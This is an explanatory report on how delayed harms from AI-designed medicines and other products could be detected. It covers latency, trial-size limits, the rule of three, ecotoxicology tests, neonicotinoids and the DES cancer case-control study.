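# Detecting AI-caused harms that appear years after deployment

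## Delayed harm and the AI outputs that could cause it

A delayed harm is an illness, injury or other damage that becomes visible only years or decades after its cause began to act. Medicines, industrial chemicals, introduced species and government policies have all caused such harms. Doctors, ecologists and statisticians found many of them by fairly ordinary means, such as hospital records, long follow-up studies and counts of wild animals, but they missed some for a very long time.

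AI systems, software that learns patterns from data to predict or generate something, now help design products of the same kinds. An *AI output* is anything such a system designed, drafted or recommended that people then use, whether a molecule, an organism or a policy. A molecule acts on the body in the same way whether a person or an AI system designed it, so the older methods of finding delayed harm apply to AI outputs too. But if design becomes cheap, more new products may arrive each year, and more of them may be unlike anything with a long safety record.

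### Five terms

An invented pill, on sale from 2027, will serve as the example for each.

- *Exposure* is contact between a product and a person, animal or place, and also the record of that contact. A woman who takes the pill in March 2027 has had an exposure, and her prescription is the record of it.
- *Latency* is the time between first exposure and the point at which someone can observe the harm. If the pill causes a tumour that no doctor could detect before 2042, the latency is 15 years.
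- The *background rate* is how often the harm occurs without the exposure. If one in 100,000 people who never took the pill develops the same tumour each year, that is the background rate.
- A *signal* is a pattern in the data that suggests, but does not prove, that a product causes a harm. Three doctors in different cities who each report the tumour in a user of the pill have produced a signal.
- *Attribution* means showing that a particular product caused an observed harm. Researchers who find the tumour far more often in users than in similar non-users, and who can rule out smoking and other drugs as the reason, are close to attributing it to the pill.

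A long latency makes attribution harder. Over 15 years, clinics discard prescription records, patients move house and take other medicines, and companies merge or close. By the time a doctor finds the tumour, there may be no evidence left of the exposure.

### Late harms and untested domains

A harm can stay hidden because it takes time to appear or because nobody is looking in the right place. An *untested domain* is a species, population, setting or type of product unlike those on which people checked a test or a model, and a harm there may come very fast. Suppose that the pill passes every trial in adults, but patients excrete part of it and the residue kills a species of river fish within a week. The people responsible for the pill's safety study patients, and the people who count fish have no reason to suspect a pill. The deaths could go unexplained for ten years, and in hindsight the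 case would look like a delayed harm, although only the discovery of its cause was delayed.

The two problems need different remedies. A one-year trial cannot reveal a harm that takes 15 years to appear, however many people enrol. Detecting it requires waiting and keeping good records. In the case of the fish, waiting would not have helped, but a week-long test on that species would have been enough. Some products have both problems. A drug tested only in adults might injure the children of women who took it while pregnant, and the injury might not show until those children had grown up.

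### How exposure builds up during the latency

If 100,000 people a year start taking a pill whose harm takes 15 years to appear, 15 × 100,000 = 1.5 million people will have started before the first users fall ill. More generally, with *n* new users a year and a latency of *L* years, *n* × *L* people will have taken the product before anyone could have observed the harm in a patient.

If the pill eventually harms one user in 1,000 and stopping it does not undo the damage, each year's new users will account for 100 cases. By the day the first users fall ill, 1,500 cases will be unavoidable even if the company withdraws the pill that day. If doctors and regulators need five more years to recognise the problem and act, the totals rise to 2 million users and 2,000 cases. The last of these patients would fall ill 15 years after the withdrawal and 35 years after the launch.

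Whether anyone notices the first 100 cases depends on the disease's background rate and on how well the records show when each person started. The table compares a rare disease (one case a year per 100,000 people) with a common one (500 cases) in the year the first users fall ill.

| Disease | People examined | Cases expected without the pill | Cases with the pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | The 100,000 who started in the first year | 1 | 101 |
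| Rare | All 1.5 million users | 15 | 115 |
| Common | The 100,000 who started in the first year | 500 | 600 |
| Common | All 1.5 million users | 7,500 | 7,600 |

A rare disease stands out whether or not an analyst can identify the pill's earliest users. With a common disease, an analyst who can identify them sees a rise of 20 per cent, which is hard to miss. An analyst who knows only who has ever taken the pill sees a rise of 1.3 per cent, because the 1.4 million people who started later have not yet reached the end of the latency period and dilute the effect. A slightly older or heavier group of patients could produce a rise that small without the pill.

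These calculations are simplified. Real latencies vary around an average, so a few cases would appear well before year 15. Those early cases offer the best chance of reducing the total, but they are few and easy to attribute to chance.

### AI-designed products at the end of 2026

Medicines are the outputs nearest to wide use. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, which lists drug candidates that AI helped to discover or design, showed none with full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of October 2026. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a once-daily pill for the skin disease psoriasis that blocks a protein called TYK2. The Japanese company Takeda has applied to sell it, and pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) puts the agency's decision in mid-March 2027.

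Two more AI drugs have reached Phase 3, the large trials that normally come before an application for approval. The first Phase 3 patient received Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, a pill for lung scarring, in September 2026, and a lead investigator expects approval three to four years later if all goes well. The main results for GB-0895, an asthma antibody from Generate Biomedicines, should come in late 2028 or early 2029. Neither drug is certain to succeed, since only 25 to 30 per cent of drugs move on from Phase 3, according to general FDA figures reproduced by AIAIAI.FYI. Bilodeau (2026) writes in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that few AI drugs have entered human trials and that, although they have done better than traditional drugs in Phase 1, this advantage may not hold in later testing. One well-known candidate, Verge Genomics's drug for the nerve disease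 ALS, never got beyond an early trial.

People in the industry disagree about which of these drugs count as "AI-designed". AI can help to choose the target in the body, design the molecule or predict how the molecule will behave, and there is no agreed standard for how much of this is enough. Rentosertib has a strong claim, since the paper on its Phase 2a trial credits generative AI with both the target and the molecule. Zasocitinib has a weaker claim, because Nimbus Therapeutics, which identified it in 2020, aimed at a target that researchers already knew and assessed more than 13,000 compounds with a mixture of physics-based simulation and machine learning. Peter Tummino, who runs research at Nimbus, has declined to call it the first AI-approved drug, AIAIAI.FYI reports. The pharmaphorum article on the FDA's review does not mention AI.

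China may already have approved an AI-developed drug, which the FDA has not done, depending on what counts as one. 刘's *我国首款AI辅助创新药获批上市* (2026), published in the newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* in September, reported that the country's first AI-assisted original drug had "recently" won conditional approval. It described a COVID-19 pill with the brand name 艾普司韦, which Westlake University in Hangzhou developed with an affiliated laboratory and company. Two secondhand reports confirm the approval. *国家药监局批准4款创新药上市* (2026), on the financial portal Eastmoney (东方财富网), relayed the announcement by China's National Medical Products Administration on 30 July, and the *Securities Times* (证券时报) carried it the same morning under the same title. The approval therefore dates from July at the latest. It covers adults with mild or moderate COVID-19. Neither version of the announcement mentions AI.

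The "AI-assisted" label therefore rests on the developers' account, which is at least specific. Huang Jing, a professor at Westlake, told 刘 that the team began with a library of 49 billion compounds, each identified by a DNA tag. AI models helped set the conditions for screening the library, and the screen left just over 100 promising compounds. The target was an enzyme that the virus needs to copy itself. Using a model it had built for this enzyme, the team then picked nine compounds for the chemists to make and test, and six of them strongly blocked the enzyme. For two more years, the team fed its laboratory results back into the model and used the new predictions to plan the next experiments.

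A month earlier, 高 and 刘 (2026) gave a different account of the same pill on a Hangzhou news site, in *创历年新高，位居全国前列！杭州今年第5个1类创新药获批*. They credit the DNA-tagged library, call the pill the world's first original small-molecule success from that technique, and do not mention AI. The two accounts are compatible, since the model was used to choose among compounds from the library, but the same drug can easily count as an AI product in one list and not in another. A researcher in 2041 who wanted to know whether AI-designed drugs had done more delayed harm than others would first need to identify them, and could not do so from the approval notice.

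The Hangzhou report also describes the pill as safe, on the grounds that it did well in laboratory and clinical studies and that the way it binds to the enzyme makes unwanted effects elsewhere in the body unlikely. These are reasonable grounds for approving a drug, but they provide little evidence about harms that take many years to appear, because the whole project, from discovery to the end of the clinical trials, took three and a half years. The report also calls the molecule's basic structure entirely new, so the drug has no close relatives with decades of use.

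These medicines are too new for anyone to know much about any delayed harm they might cause. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, so a harm that takes 15 years to appear could not show up in even the earliest volunteers until 2035. For patients who bought the Chinese pill in its first months on sale, such a harm could not show up until 2041. A clean safety record at the end of 2026 would be very weak evidence that either drug is free of late harms. It would be somewhat better evidence against fast harms, but only in the kinds of patients doctors have treated and monitored.

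The design of organisms with AI is at an earlier stage. *Generative AI for Biosciences* (Zhang, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by King and colleagues in which AI models designed whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses were viable. Governments already use AI tools when they draft policies.

### Monitoring the system and monitoring the product

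Two separate sets of rules apply to an AI output after its release. Some rules cover the AI system. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, requires providers of high-risk systems to collect data on how those systems perform in use. Other rules, mostly much older, cover the product. Drug regulators practise *post-market monitoring*, the collection of safety data after a product is on sale, for every medicine, whatever its origin. In the Chinese approval, according to 东方财富网, the regulator ordered the company to continue its research, meet the conditions of the approval by a deadline and hand over the results promptly. Those duties apply to the pill and would be the same if a chemist had found the molecule without AI.

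A harmful drug can be taken off the market without anyone knowing how it was designed, which is mostly good for patients. But suppose that one AI system helped to design ten drugs and that the same gap in its training data affected all ten. Monitoring each drug would detect, at best, that drug's own harm. To warn users of the other nine, someone would have to trace the harm to the AI system, which requires a record of what each version of each system contributed. The Westlake team retrained its model repeatedly over two years, so the version that chose the molecule might no longer exist by the time a late harm appeared. Monitoring only the AI system would not be enough either, because a model can work as its makers intended and pass every check on its behaviour while a molecule it picked harms patients.

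Attributing harm to an AI system thus requires a further step after attributing it to a product, and this step will be easier for some drugs than for others. Takeda's zasocitinib blocks TYK2, as does Sotyktu, which Bristol Myers Squibb has sold for psoriasis since 2022. If blocking TYK2 is itself harmful in the long run, Sotyktu's users should be harmed too, probably sooner, and the software that helped to find zasocitinib would not be to blame. If only zasocitinib's users fell ill, suspicion would shift to the molecule and the methods used to select it. Rentosertib can't be compared with another fibrosis drug in this way because, according to one of its lead investigators, nobody had previously linked its target to fibrosis.

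## Tests before release and what they miss

A company that wants to sell a new medicine tests it first in cells and animals and then in people. Phase 1 trials usually check a few dozen volunteers for immediate ill effects. Phase 2 trials test doses in patients, and Phase 3 trials compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. These tests are good at catching drugs that quickly harm many people, but they often miss harms that are rare or slow to appear.

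### How many people, and for how long

For a pill that patients will take for years, the usual numbers come from ICH E1, a guideline that regulators in the European Union, Japan and the United States agreed in the 1990s. The text is in the European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995). It applies to long-term treatment of conditions that do not threaten life, and it recommends that a company treat:

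- about 1,500 people in total, including those who take the drug only briefly
- 300 to 600 people for six months
- 100 people for at least a year

Japan accepted totals as low as 500 patients because it required monitoring after launch. A company can usually apply for approval with the six-month results. Under the guideline, the United States and Japan need the one-year results before approving the drug, while Europe may receive them afterwards. Some medicines for long-term use have reached the market with fewer patients than this.

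The regulators chose these durations because most known side effects first appear, and are most frequent, in the first few months of treatment. They acknowledged that information on the timing of side effects was incomplete, and that the figure of 100 people for a year was largely a judgement. It is hard to check from trials whether most side effects appear early, because a one-year trial cannot detect a side effect that begins in the tenth year of treatment. The regulators also did not expect trials before sale to describe harms that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000.

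The guideline allows exceptions. A company needs more patients or longer trials if animal studies, related drugs or the way the body handles the drug give reason to suspect a late harm. It may also need them if the drug's benefit is small, or if the evidence of benefit rests on a surrogate endpoint, a short-term measure used in place of the outcome that matters. The exception for late harms only helps when somebody already suspects one. The record of similar drugs can raise or ease that suspicion, but a drug with a new structure and a new target has no such record. Because so little is known about it, it may be tested for only the standard one year.

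Animal cancer studies partly make up for the short human trials. Laboratories give rats or mice the drug every day for up to about two years, which is most of a rodent's life, and then examine their organs for tumours. No other routine test before sale covers most of a lifetime. Companies normally need these studies for drugs that patients will take for six months or more.

Rodent cancer studies use small groups, commonly about 50 animals of each sex at each dose, so laboratories give high doses to make tumours frequent enough to see. At those doses, some substances cause tumours in rodents through mechanisms that do not operate in people, and a substance that is harmless to rodents may still harm people. Since 2022, international rules have let a company argue, from other evidence about the drug, that a two-year rat study would add nothing useful. Because these studies look for cancer, a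 drug that slowly damaged memory could pass all of them.

### The rule of three

If *n* people take a drug in a trial and none is harmed, the true risk of harm, *p*, may still be above zero. A short calculation shows how high it could plausibly be.

The chance that one person escapes harm is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* escape is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of *p* that would have made such a clean result less than 5 per cent likely. The highest value they cannot rule out therefore satisfies

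(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. So *n* × *p* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

| People treated, none harmed | The true risk could still be |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 600 | 1 in 200 |
| 1,500 | 1 in 500 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The European Medicines Agency gives the same upper limit of 3 per cent for the risk of a serious side effect when 100 people are followed for a year without one. If a million people later took a drug with a risk of 1 in 500, 2,000 of them would be harmed.

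These limits are also optimistic, because they assume that doctors recognise every case caused by the drug. That is plausible for a disease almost nobody gets otherwise. But if the background rate is 1 per cent and the drug raises it to 1.1 per cent, the extra risk is 1 in 1,000. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, a trial would need about 163,000 people in each group, which is more than any company enrols before sale.

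These limits are even looser when harm is delayed. Let *F* be the share of all eventual cases that appear before the trial ends. A trial can only reveal those cases, so the limit becomes *p* ≈ 3/(*n* × *F*). If one case in 100 appears within a year, a one-year trial of 1,500 people that finds no cases cannot rule out a risk as high as 3/(1,500 × 0.01), or 20 per cent. If the harm always takes more than a year to appear, *F* is zero and the trial sets no limit, whatever its size, because it would find no cases even if the drug eventually harmed everyone who took it.

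### Trials of two AI-designed drugs

ICH E1 applies to zasocitinib, the Takeda psoriasis pill that the FDA is reviewing, because psoriasis is not life-threatening. Takeda has gone well beyond the guideline's minimum. Its application includes data from nearly 3,000 patients, pharmaphorum reports, although some of the patients in the Phase 3 trials took a placebo or another drug.

| Drug | Trial | Participants | Length |
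|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Phase 3, against placebo and apremilast | 693 | 52 weeks |
| Zasocitinib | Phase 3, against placebo and apremilast | 1,108 | 60 weeks, with a period off the drug for some |
| Zasocitinib | Phase 3, against Sotyktu | 606 | 16 weeks, plus 4 weeks of safety follow-up |
| Zasocitinib | Long-term safety study | about 1,300 (estimate) | up to 4 years of treatment |
| Rentosertib | Phase 2a, against placebo | 71 | 12 weeks |
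| Rentosertib | Phase 3, against placebo | 320 (planned) | 52 weeks |

The safety figures for the first two trials come from Takeda's *Zasocitinib's Promising Phase 3 Psoriasis Results* (2026). In the first 16 weeks, 62.1 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had at least one unwanted medical event, against 46.9 per cent on placebo and 50.5 per cent on apremilast, an older psoriasis pill. The most common were nose and throat infections, including colds, and acne. Serious events, a category that includes hospital admissions and deaths, affected 3.0 per cent of patients on zasocitinib, 1.5 per cent on apremilast and fewer than 1 per cent on placebo.

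Takeda described zasocitinib as generally well tolerated, with no new safety signals. *Once-Daily Pill Zasocitinib Clears Psoriasis at Toughest Sites* (Atta, 2026) called the rate of serious events low overall but somewhat higher with the drug than in the other two groups. Within four months, at least two more patients in every 100 had serious events on zasocitinib than on placebo. The difference may be due to chance, or the events may be unrelated to the drug. Takeda's announcement does not list the events, and a reviewer would want to see that list before considering harms that might appear in year 15.

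Both trials lasted a year or more, but these figures and the planned comparisons with placebo stop at week 16. The planned comparisons with apremilast stop at week 24. After that, doctors can still record what happens to patients on zasocitinib, but they have no untreated group from the same trial to compare them with.

Campbell (2026), in *EADV 2026*, reported that in the trial against Sotyktu, 36.5 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at week 16, compared with 13.9 per cent on Sotyktu, and that Takeda again found no new safety signals. This trial has a different limitation, because both drugs block TYK2. Any harm from blocking it could affect both groups alike, so comparing them could show little or no difference.

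There is some reason to watch this family of drugs for late harms. TYK2 belongs to a group of enzymes called JAKs, and older drugs that block other JAKs carry warnings about heart attacks and cancer. Takeda hopes zasocitinib avoids these risks by acting almost entirely on TYK2. In laboratory tests, it was more than a million times as selective for TYK2 as for other JAKs. AJMC reported that none of the serious events associated with the broader drugs occurred in an earlier Phase 2b trial, but that trial lasted only 12 weeks, which is too short to show much about cancer risk.

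The long-term study should provide better evidence. UC Davis' *A Phase 3, Multicenter, Open-Label Study to Evaluate the Long-term Safety* describes 52 weeks of treatment, up to 156 more, and then four weeks of follow-up. Veeva's trial listing estimates 1,300 participants, some of whom join directly at the second stage. If all 1,300 stayed for the full period and none had a particular harm, the rule of three would put the risk of that harm within the period below about 1 in 430. Some will leave early, perhaps because of side effects. Everyone in the study takes zasocitinib, so researchers will have to get the background rate from another source. They can manage this for a very rare disease, but it is difficult for heart attacks. According to Syfrah, a second extension study, in patients with psoriatic arthritis, allows up to two years of treatment after a one-year trial.

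Rentosertib is different because its patients are much sicker. Median survival with their lung disease, idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is roughly two to four years after diagnosis, according to Insilico Medicine (2026). ICH E1 does not cover drugs for life-threatening conditions, and the published trials are correspondingly small. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes a Phase 1 trial in 78 healthy participants. The Phase 2a trial assigned 71 patients at 22 Chinese sites to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks.

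Insilico Medicine reported that rates of side effects in that trial were similar in all four groups and that most side effects were mild to moderate. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium among the less common ones. Only about 53 of the 71 patients took the drug. By the rule of three, a harm that none of them had could still affect nearly 6 per cent of patients within 12 weeks.

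The Phase 3 trial will treat patients for 52 weeks, and Insilico mentions no later follow-up in its description. If half of the 320 patients take rentosertib and none of them suffers a particular harm in that year, the one-year risk of that harm could still be nearly 2 per cent. Accepting this uncertainty is reasonable for a patient who may otherwise have three years to live, and a harm that takes 15 years to appear would be a minor worry. Such a late harm would matter much more if doctors later gave the drug to healthier people. Insilico is also studying whether blocking the drug's target slows processes linked to ageing, though it states that the findings do not make rentosertib an anti-ageing therapy. People who took an anti-ageing drug at 50 might live another 35 years, and trials in patients with failing lungs would provide very little evidence about their long-term risks.

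AI has shortened the part of this work that comes before the trials, but not the time needed for observation during them. Insilico's team took roughly 18 months to get from identifying the target to choosing a molecule for formal preclinical development. The company says it reaches that stage in 12 to 18 months on average, compared with 2.5 to 4 years by traditional methods.

### Tests on a few species

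Medicines and pesticides also reach animals that nobody meant to treat. Laboratories try to predict the effects by testing a few species that are easy to keep, such as the water flea *Daphnia magna*, the zebrafish and the fathead minnow. In a typical short test, they expose groups of animals to several concentrations of a chemical for a fixed time and work out the concentration that kills half of them, which toxicologists call the LC50.

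Tests can miss harms to species they don't include. Standard tests did not reveal that a cattle painkiller would kill vultures in Asia, or that a chemical from tyres would kill coho salmon at concentrations at least 100 times lower than those that affect the usual test fish.

Testing more species would help, but no list of test species could be complete. Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci (2026), in *Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss*, put the number of registered chemicals at around 350,000 and living species at 5 to 11 million or more. Even with 5 million species, there would be 1.75 trillion chemical-species pairs. Toxicologists have tested a tiny fraction of these pairs and must extrapolate to the rest.

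Toxicity tests cover few species, even for heavily used products and animals of obvious value. Van der Sluijs, Amaral-Rogers and colleagues (2014), in *Conclusions of the Worldwide Integrated Assessment*, drew on more than 800 papers about neonicotinoid insecticides and the similar insecticide fipronil. They found that researchers had tested toxicity in four of the roughly 25,000 known bee species.

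Laboratories can also test the wrong substance. Chemicals break down in soil and water, and the products sometimes do more damage than the original. Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci give the example of nonylphenol polyethoxylates, a group of industrial detergents. Their main breakdown product in the environment, nonylphenol, acts like the hormone oestrogen, but the detergents themselves do not, so testing only the detergents would miss this effect.

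Scientists have tied serious damage to wildlife to relatively few of the 350,000 chemicals, but that is weak evidence that the others are safe. People notice dead vultures and salmon, but biologists have not named most species, and one of those could disappear without anyone knowing. Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci call it "an untenable conclusion" that the system must work tolerably well because there are so few proven cases. Their argument does not show that many chemicals are doing hidden damage.

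### Damage that builds up: the neonicotinoids

Neonicotinoid insecticides show how a test before release can be too short. The first, imidacloprid, went on sale in 1991, and neonicotinoids now make up about a third of the world insecticide market. Farmers often apply them as a seed coating, which the growing plant absorbs into its tissues. Regulators assessed them before approval, but van der Sluijs and colleagues found that the laboratory tests typically lasted 48 or 96 hours and counted deaths, and that many used *Daphnia magna*, which is insensitive to these insecticides. In soil, a neonicotinoid can take more than 1,000 days to fall to half its original amount.

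A short test is inadequate because an animal that survives four days can still die later. Sánchez-Bayo and Tennekes (2020) explain why in *Time-Cumulative Toxicity of Neonicotinoids*. A neonicotinoid molecule attaches to a receptor on an insect's nerve cells, where a natural signalling chemical would normally attach briefly and then break down. The insecticide stays attached, overstimulates the cell and eventually kills it. The insect dies once it has lost enough nerve cells. A high dose does this in hours, but a low dose may take many days, during which the insect can look healthy.

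The mathematics takes two steps. If the concentration *C* stays constant and the molecules never let go, the number of blocked receptors grows in proportion to *C* × *t*, where *t* is the time of exposure. When the harm simply follows that number, half the concentration takes twice as long to kill. Toxicologists call this Haber's rule. But if each blocked receptor also goes on causing permanent damage, the total damage depends on how many receptors are blocked and on how long each has been blocked. Adding this up over time gives a quantity proportional to *C* × *t*². The general form is

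*C* × *tⁿ* = constant,

where *n* is now an exponent that researchers estimate from experiments. An *n* of 1 is Haber's rule, and any value above 1 means that time strengthens the effect.

Under Haber's rule, the lethal concentration is 28 times lower on day 28 than on day 1, but if the exponent *n* is 2, it is 784 times lower (28²). Sánchez-Bayo and Tennekes compared these predictions with experiments by van den Brink and colleagues on young mayflies, which live in fresh water. The lethal concentration of imidacloprid fell by a factor of 187 to 700, which corresponds to exponents of about 1.6 to 2.

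The evidence for *n* above 1 is good but not uniform. Sánchez-Bayo and Tennekes analysed 36 tests on aquatic animals with four neonicotinoids, and the exponent was above 1 in every one. However, they had set out to list cases in which time strengthened the effect, so their result does not show how common the pattern is. Six further mayfly tests by van den Brink's team followed Haber's rule instead. The figures of 187 and 700 also come from comparing separate short and long experiments, and the size of the fall varied with the season. This dispute hardly affects whether short tests are adequate, because even Haber's rule implies a 28-fold fall, which a test that ends after a day or two will miss.

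To set a safe level, regulators divide the result of a short test by a safety factor, which in Europe is commonly 100 for tests of this kind. With an exponent of 2, the lethal concentration falls 49-fold between a 96-hour test and day 28. The factor of 100 covers that fall but leaves only a factor of two for differences between species and everything else. From a 48-hour test, the fall is 196-fold, which exceeds the safety factor.

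To fix this, Sánchez-Bayo and Tennekes recommend keeping the usual equipment and range of concentrations, but counting deaths on, for instance, days 1, 2, 4, 7, 14 and 21. If the total dose needed to kill falls as the test goes on, the damage is building up faster than Haber's rule predicts. Test guidelines with fixed durations do not require this check. A 21-day test would still miss a harm that took years, but it could show that time matters for a given chemical, which would be a reason for longer studies.

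Counting deaths in a tank also misses other harms. Van der Sluijs and colleagues found that, in controlled experiments, realistic doses of neonicotinoids impaired bees' navigation, learning and resistance to disease, and exposed bumblebee colonies produced significantly fewer queens. Field studies of free-living colonies were few and largely inconsistent, often because the supposedly unexposed colonies also contained neonicotinoids. Once a product is used everywhere, there may be no unexposed group left for measuring a background rate.

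Approving products one at a time can also miss the effects of combined exposure. Regulators limited how much of a neonicotinoid a farmer could use in each application, but not how much all farmers could use in total. They also assessed each compound separately, although all neonicotinoids act on the same receptor and a bee could be exposed to several at once. The same could happen with AI-designed pesticides or medicines if many companies used similar software to aim at the same target.

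### Predicting toxicity by computer

The best argument for predicting toxicity by computer is that no laboratory can test trillions of combinations. Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci want their field to adopt such methods quickly, along with other tests that do not use animals. A model can screen a molecule before it is made, when dropping it costs almost nothing and nobody has been exposed.

A toxicity model learns from chemicals whose test results are known. It converts each molecule into numbers that describe features such as weight, solubility and structural fragments, then looks for combinations that separate harmful from harmless substances. Its predictions are most reliable for molecules similar to those it learned from, a range toxicologists call the model's *applicability domain*.

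The simplest way to draw its boundary is to check that each number describing the new molecule lies between the lowest and highest values in the training data. A molecule can pass this check even if its weight and solubility, each ordinary alone, form a combination absent from the training data. A stricter method measures how similar the new molecule is to its nearest neighbours in the training data and rejects the prediction if the similarity is too low. Neither method guarantees a correct prediction, since a small change in structure sometimes turns a harmless molecule into a toxic one.

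A hypothetical example shows how useful such a model can be, and how much less it helps with molecules outside its domain. Suppose 500 of 10,000 candidate molecules are toxic. A model that catches 90 per cent of the toxic ones and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the rest passes 50 toxic molecules and 8,550 harmless ones, which cuts the toxic share from 5 per cent to 0.6 per cent. If the candidates are so unusual that the model catches only half of the toxic ones, 250 get through and the toxic share is 2.8 per cent. That is still better than no screening, but it is nearly five times the share the company expects.

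This is a practical concern because drug designers often want unusual molecules. BOOM, a 2025 benchmark, tested many models on molecules whose properties lay outside the range of the training data, and none predicted well across all the tasks. BOOM covers physical and electronic properties, such as density, but not toxicity, so it is indirect evidence here. But toxicity depends on the body as well as the molecule, so there is little reason to expect it to be easier to predict.

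AI design can make the problem worse. If a program generates thousands of molecules and keeps those that a toxicity model scores as safest, it will keep both safe molecules and ones the model wrongly scores as safe. The harder the program searches, the more wrongly scored molecules it may find. A laboratory test that does not rely on the model's training data is a useful check.

For delayed harm, the larger difficulty is a lack of long-term training data, which better software cannot make up for. A model trained on 96-hour tests predicts the result of a 96-hour test, so even a perfect one would have missed the mayflies that died in the fourth week. Long animal studies are expensive and comparatively few, and far fewer substances have good human data on harms after 15 years.

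The FDA's plan to reduce animal testing, published in April 2025, starts with monoclonal antibodies, a class of protein drugs. It relies on computer models, on human cells and miniature organ-like tissues grown in the laboratory, and on safety records from countries where people already use the drug. Antibodies are a sensible starting point because many are made to fit a human protein and may behave differently in an animal. Human tissue avoids that problem, but laboratories usually keep it alive for only weeks or months. Only the foreign safety records could include a harm that took ten years to appear, and a newly designed drug has no such records.

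Quick methods can sometimes predict a slow harm when scientists know how it begins. Many substances cause cancer by damaging DNA, and a test on bacteria can detect such damage within days, decades before a tumour would develop. Computer models have been trained on thousands of these tests, and drug regulators already accept their predictions for impurities in medicines. But both the test and any model trained on it can miss a substance that causes cancer in another way, such as by acting like a hormone at a sensitive stage of development.

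## Clusters of a rare disease: the case of diethylstilbestrol

Diethylstilbestrol, or DES, is a synthetic form of the hormone oestrogen. From the 1940s until 1971, American doctors gave it to pregnant women because they believed it prevented miscarriage. Some of these women's daughters developed a very rare cancer of the vagina or cervix in their teens and twenties. Doctors in Boston traced the cancer to the drug with a study of only eight patients.

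### Thirty years of use

Chemists in Britain first made DES in 1938. It was cheap, potent and unpatented. According to UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga* (2018), the FDA approved it for human use in 1941 and for preventing miscarriage in 1947. Advertisements in medical journals recommended it for "routine prophylaxis in ALL pregnancies".

Nobody knows how many women took diethylstilbestrol (DES). UChicago Medicine estimates that 4.8 million pregnant women in the United States did, while *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women* (White, Weir and colleagues, 2022) cites a range of 2 to 4 million. Use varied greatly between hospitals. *Diethylstilbestrol* (IARC, 2012), a review by the World Health Organization's cancer agency, cites a study of 51,000 pregnancy records from 12 American hospitals between 1959 and 1965. At the Boston Lying-In Hospital, 1.5 per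 cent of the women had taken DES, and most of those had received more than 10 grams in total. At ten of the other hospitals the share was 0.06 per cent. Most treated women outside Boston received less than a tenth of a gram.

*Does the Administration of Diethylstilbestrol during Pregnancy have Therapeutic Value* (Dieckmann, 1953) compared 840 women on DES with 806 on an identical placebo and found no reduction in miscarriages or premature births. Other trials of the early 1950s also found no benefit. Use declined, but many doctors kept prescribing DES, and ten years after Dieckmann's trial the US National Academy of Sciences still rated it "possibly effective". A reanalysis, *Dangers of diethylstilboestrol* (1978), argued that, in Dieckmann's own data, the women on DES had significantly more miscarriages, premature births and deaths of newborns. If that is right, doctors had reason to stop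 prescribing DES in 1953, even without knowing about any cancer risk.

The trial could not have revealed the cancer, because it ended soon after the babies were born. Longer follow-up might not have helped much. About 400 girls were born to the women on DES, and IARC puts an exposed daughter's risk of the cancer at 1.6 in 1,000 by the age of 39, so the expected number of cases was about 0.6. A team that examined all of them for four decades would have had a roughly even chance of finding no cases.

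### Eight patients in Boston

Between 1966 and 1969, doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital treated seven young women, aged 15 to 22, for adenocarcinoma of the vagina, a cancer that begins in gland cells. Most had the clear-cell type, in which the cells look empty under a microscope. The hospital had no earlier record of vaginal cancer in a woman under 50, according to Arizona State University's *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, a summary of the research. Arthur Herbst, the gynaecologist who collected the cases with the pathologist Robert Scully, later recalled that "none of us had heard of it in young people". The patients' main symptom was prolonged bleeding, which doctors had at first attributed to irregular periods.

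A patient's mother mentioned that she had taken DES during pregnancy and wondered whether it was linked to her daughter's illness. Herbst, his colleague Howard Ulfelder and the epidemiologist David Poskanzer then designed a case-control study to test her idea.

A case-control study starts with the disease and works back to the exposure. The researchers first assemble the cases, here the seven patients and an eighth from another hospital. They then choose controls, people without the disease from the same population. For each patient, Herbst's team found four women born at the same hospital within five days of her, 32 in all. Matching by hospital mattered because hospitals differed so much in their use of DES. Controls born at a hospital that rarely prescribed it would have made the drug appear harmful even if it was not.

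The researchers then interviewed all 40 mothers across both groups, asking the same questions about drugs they had taken, bleeding, earlier miscarriages, smoking, X-rays and breastfeeding. Asking about many exposures makes researchers less likely to settle on the first cause they suspect.

| | Mother took DES | Mother did not |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 7 | 1 |
| Controls | 0 | 32 |

The last step is to calculate how likely chance alone was to produce such a table. In seven of the eight matched groups of five women, exactly one mother had taken DES, and she was the patient's mother. If the drug had nothing to do with the cancer, the chance of this would be one in five for each group, and (1/5)⁷, or about 1 in 78,000, for all seven. The published figure, from a slightly different test, is below 1 in 100,000. UChicago Medicine says that one control mother had also taken DES, which conflicts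 with IARC's account, but even then the chance would be below 1 in 10,000.

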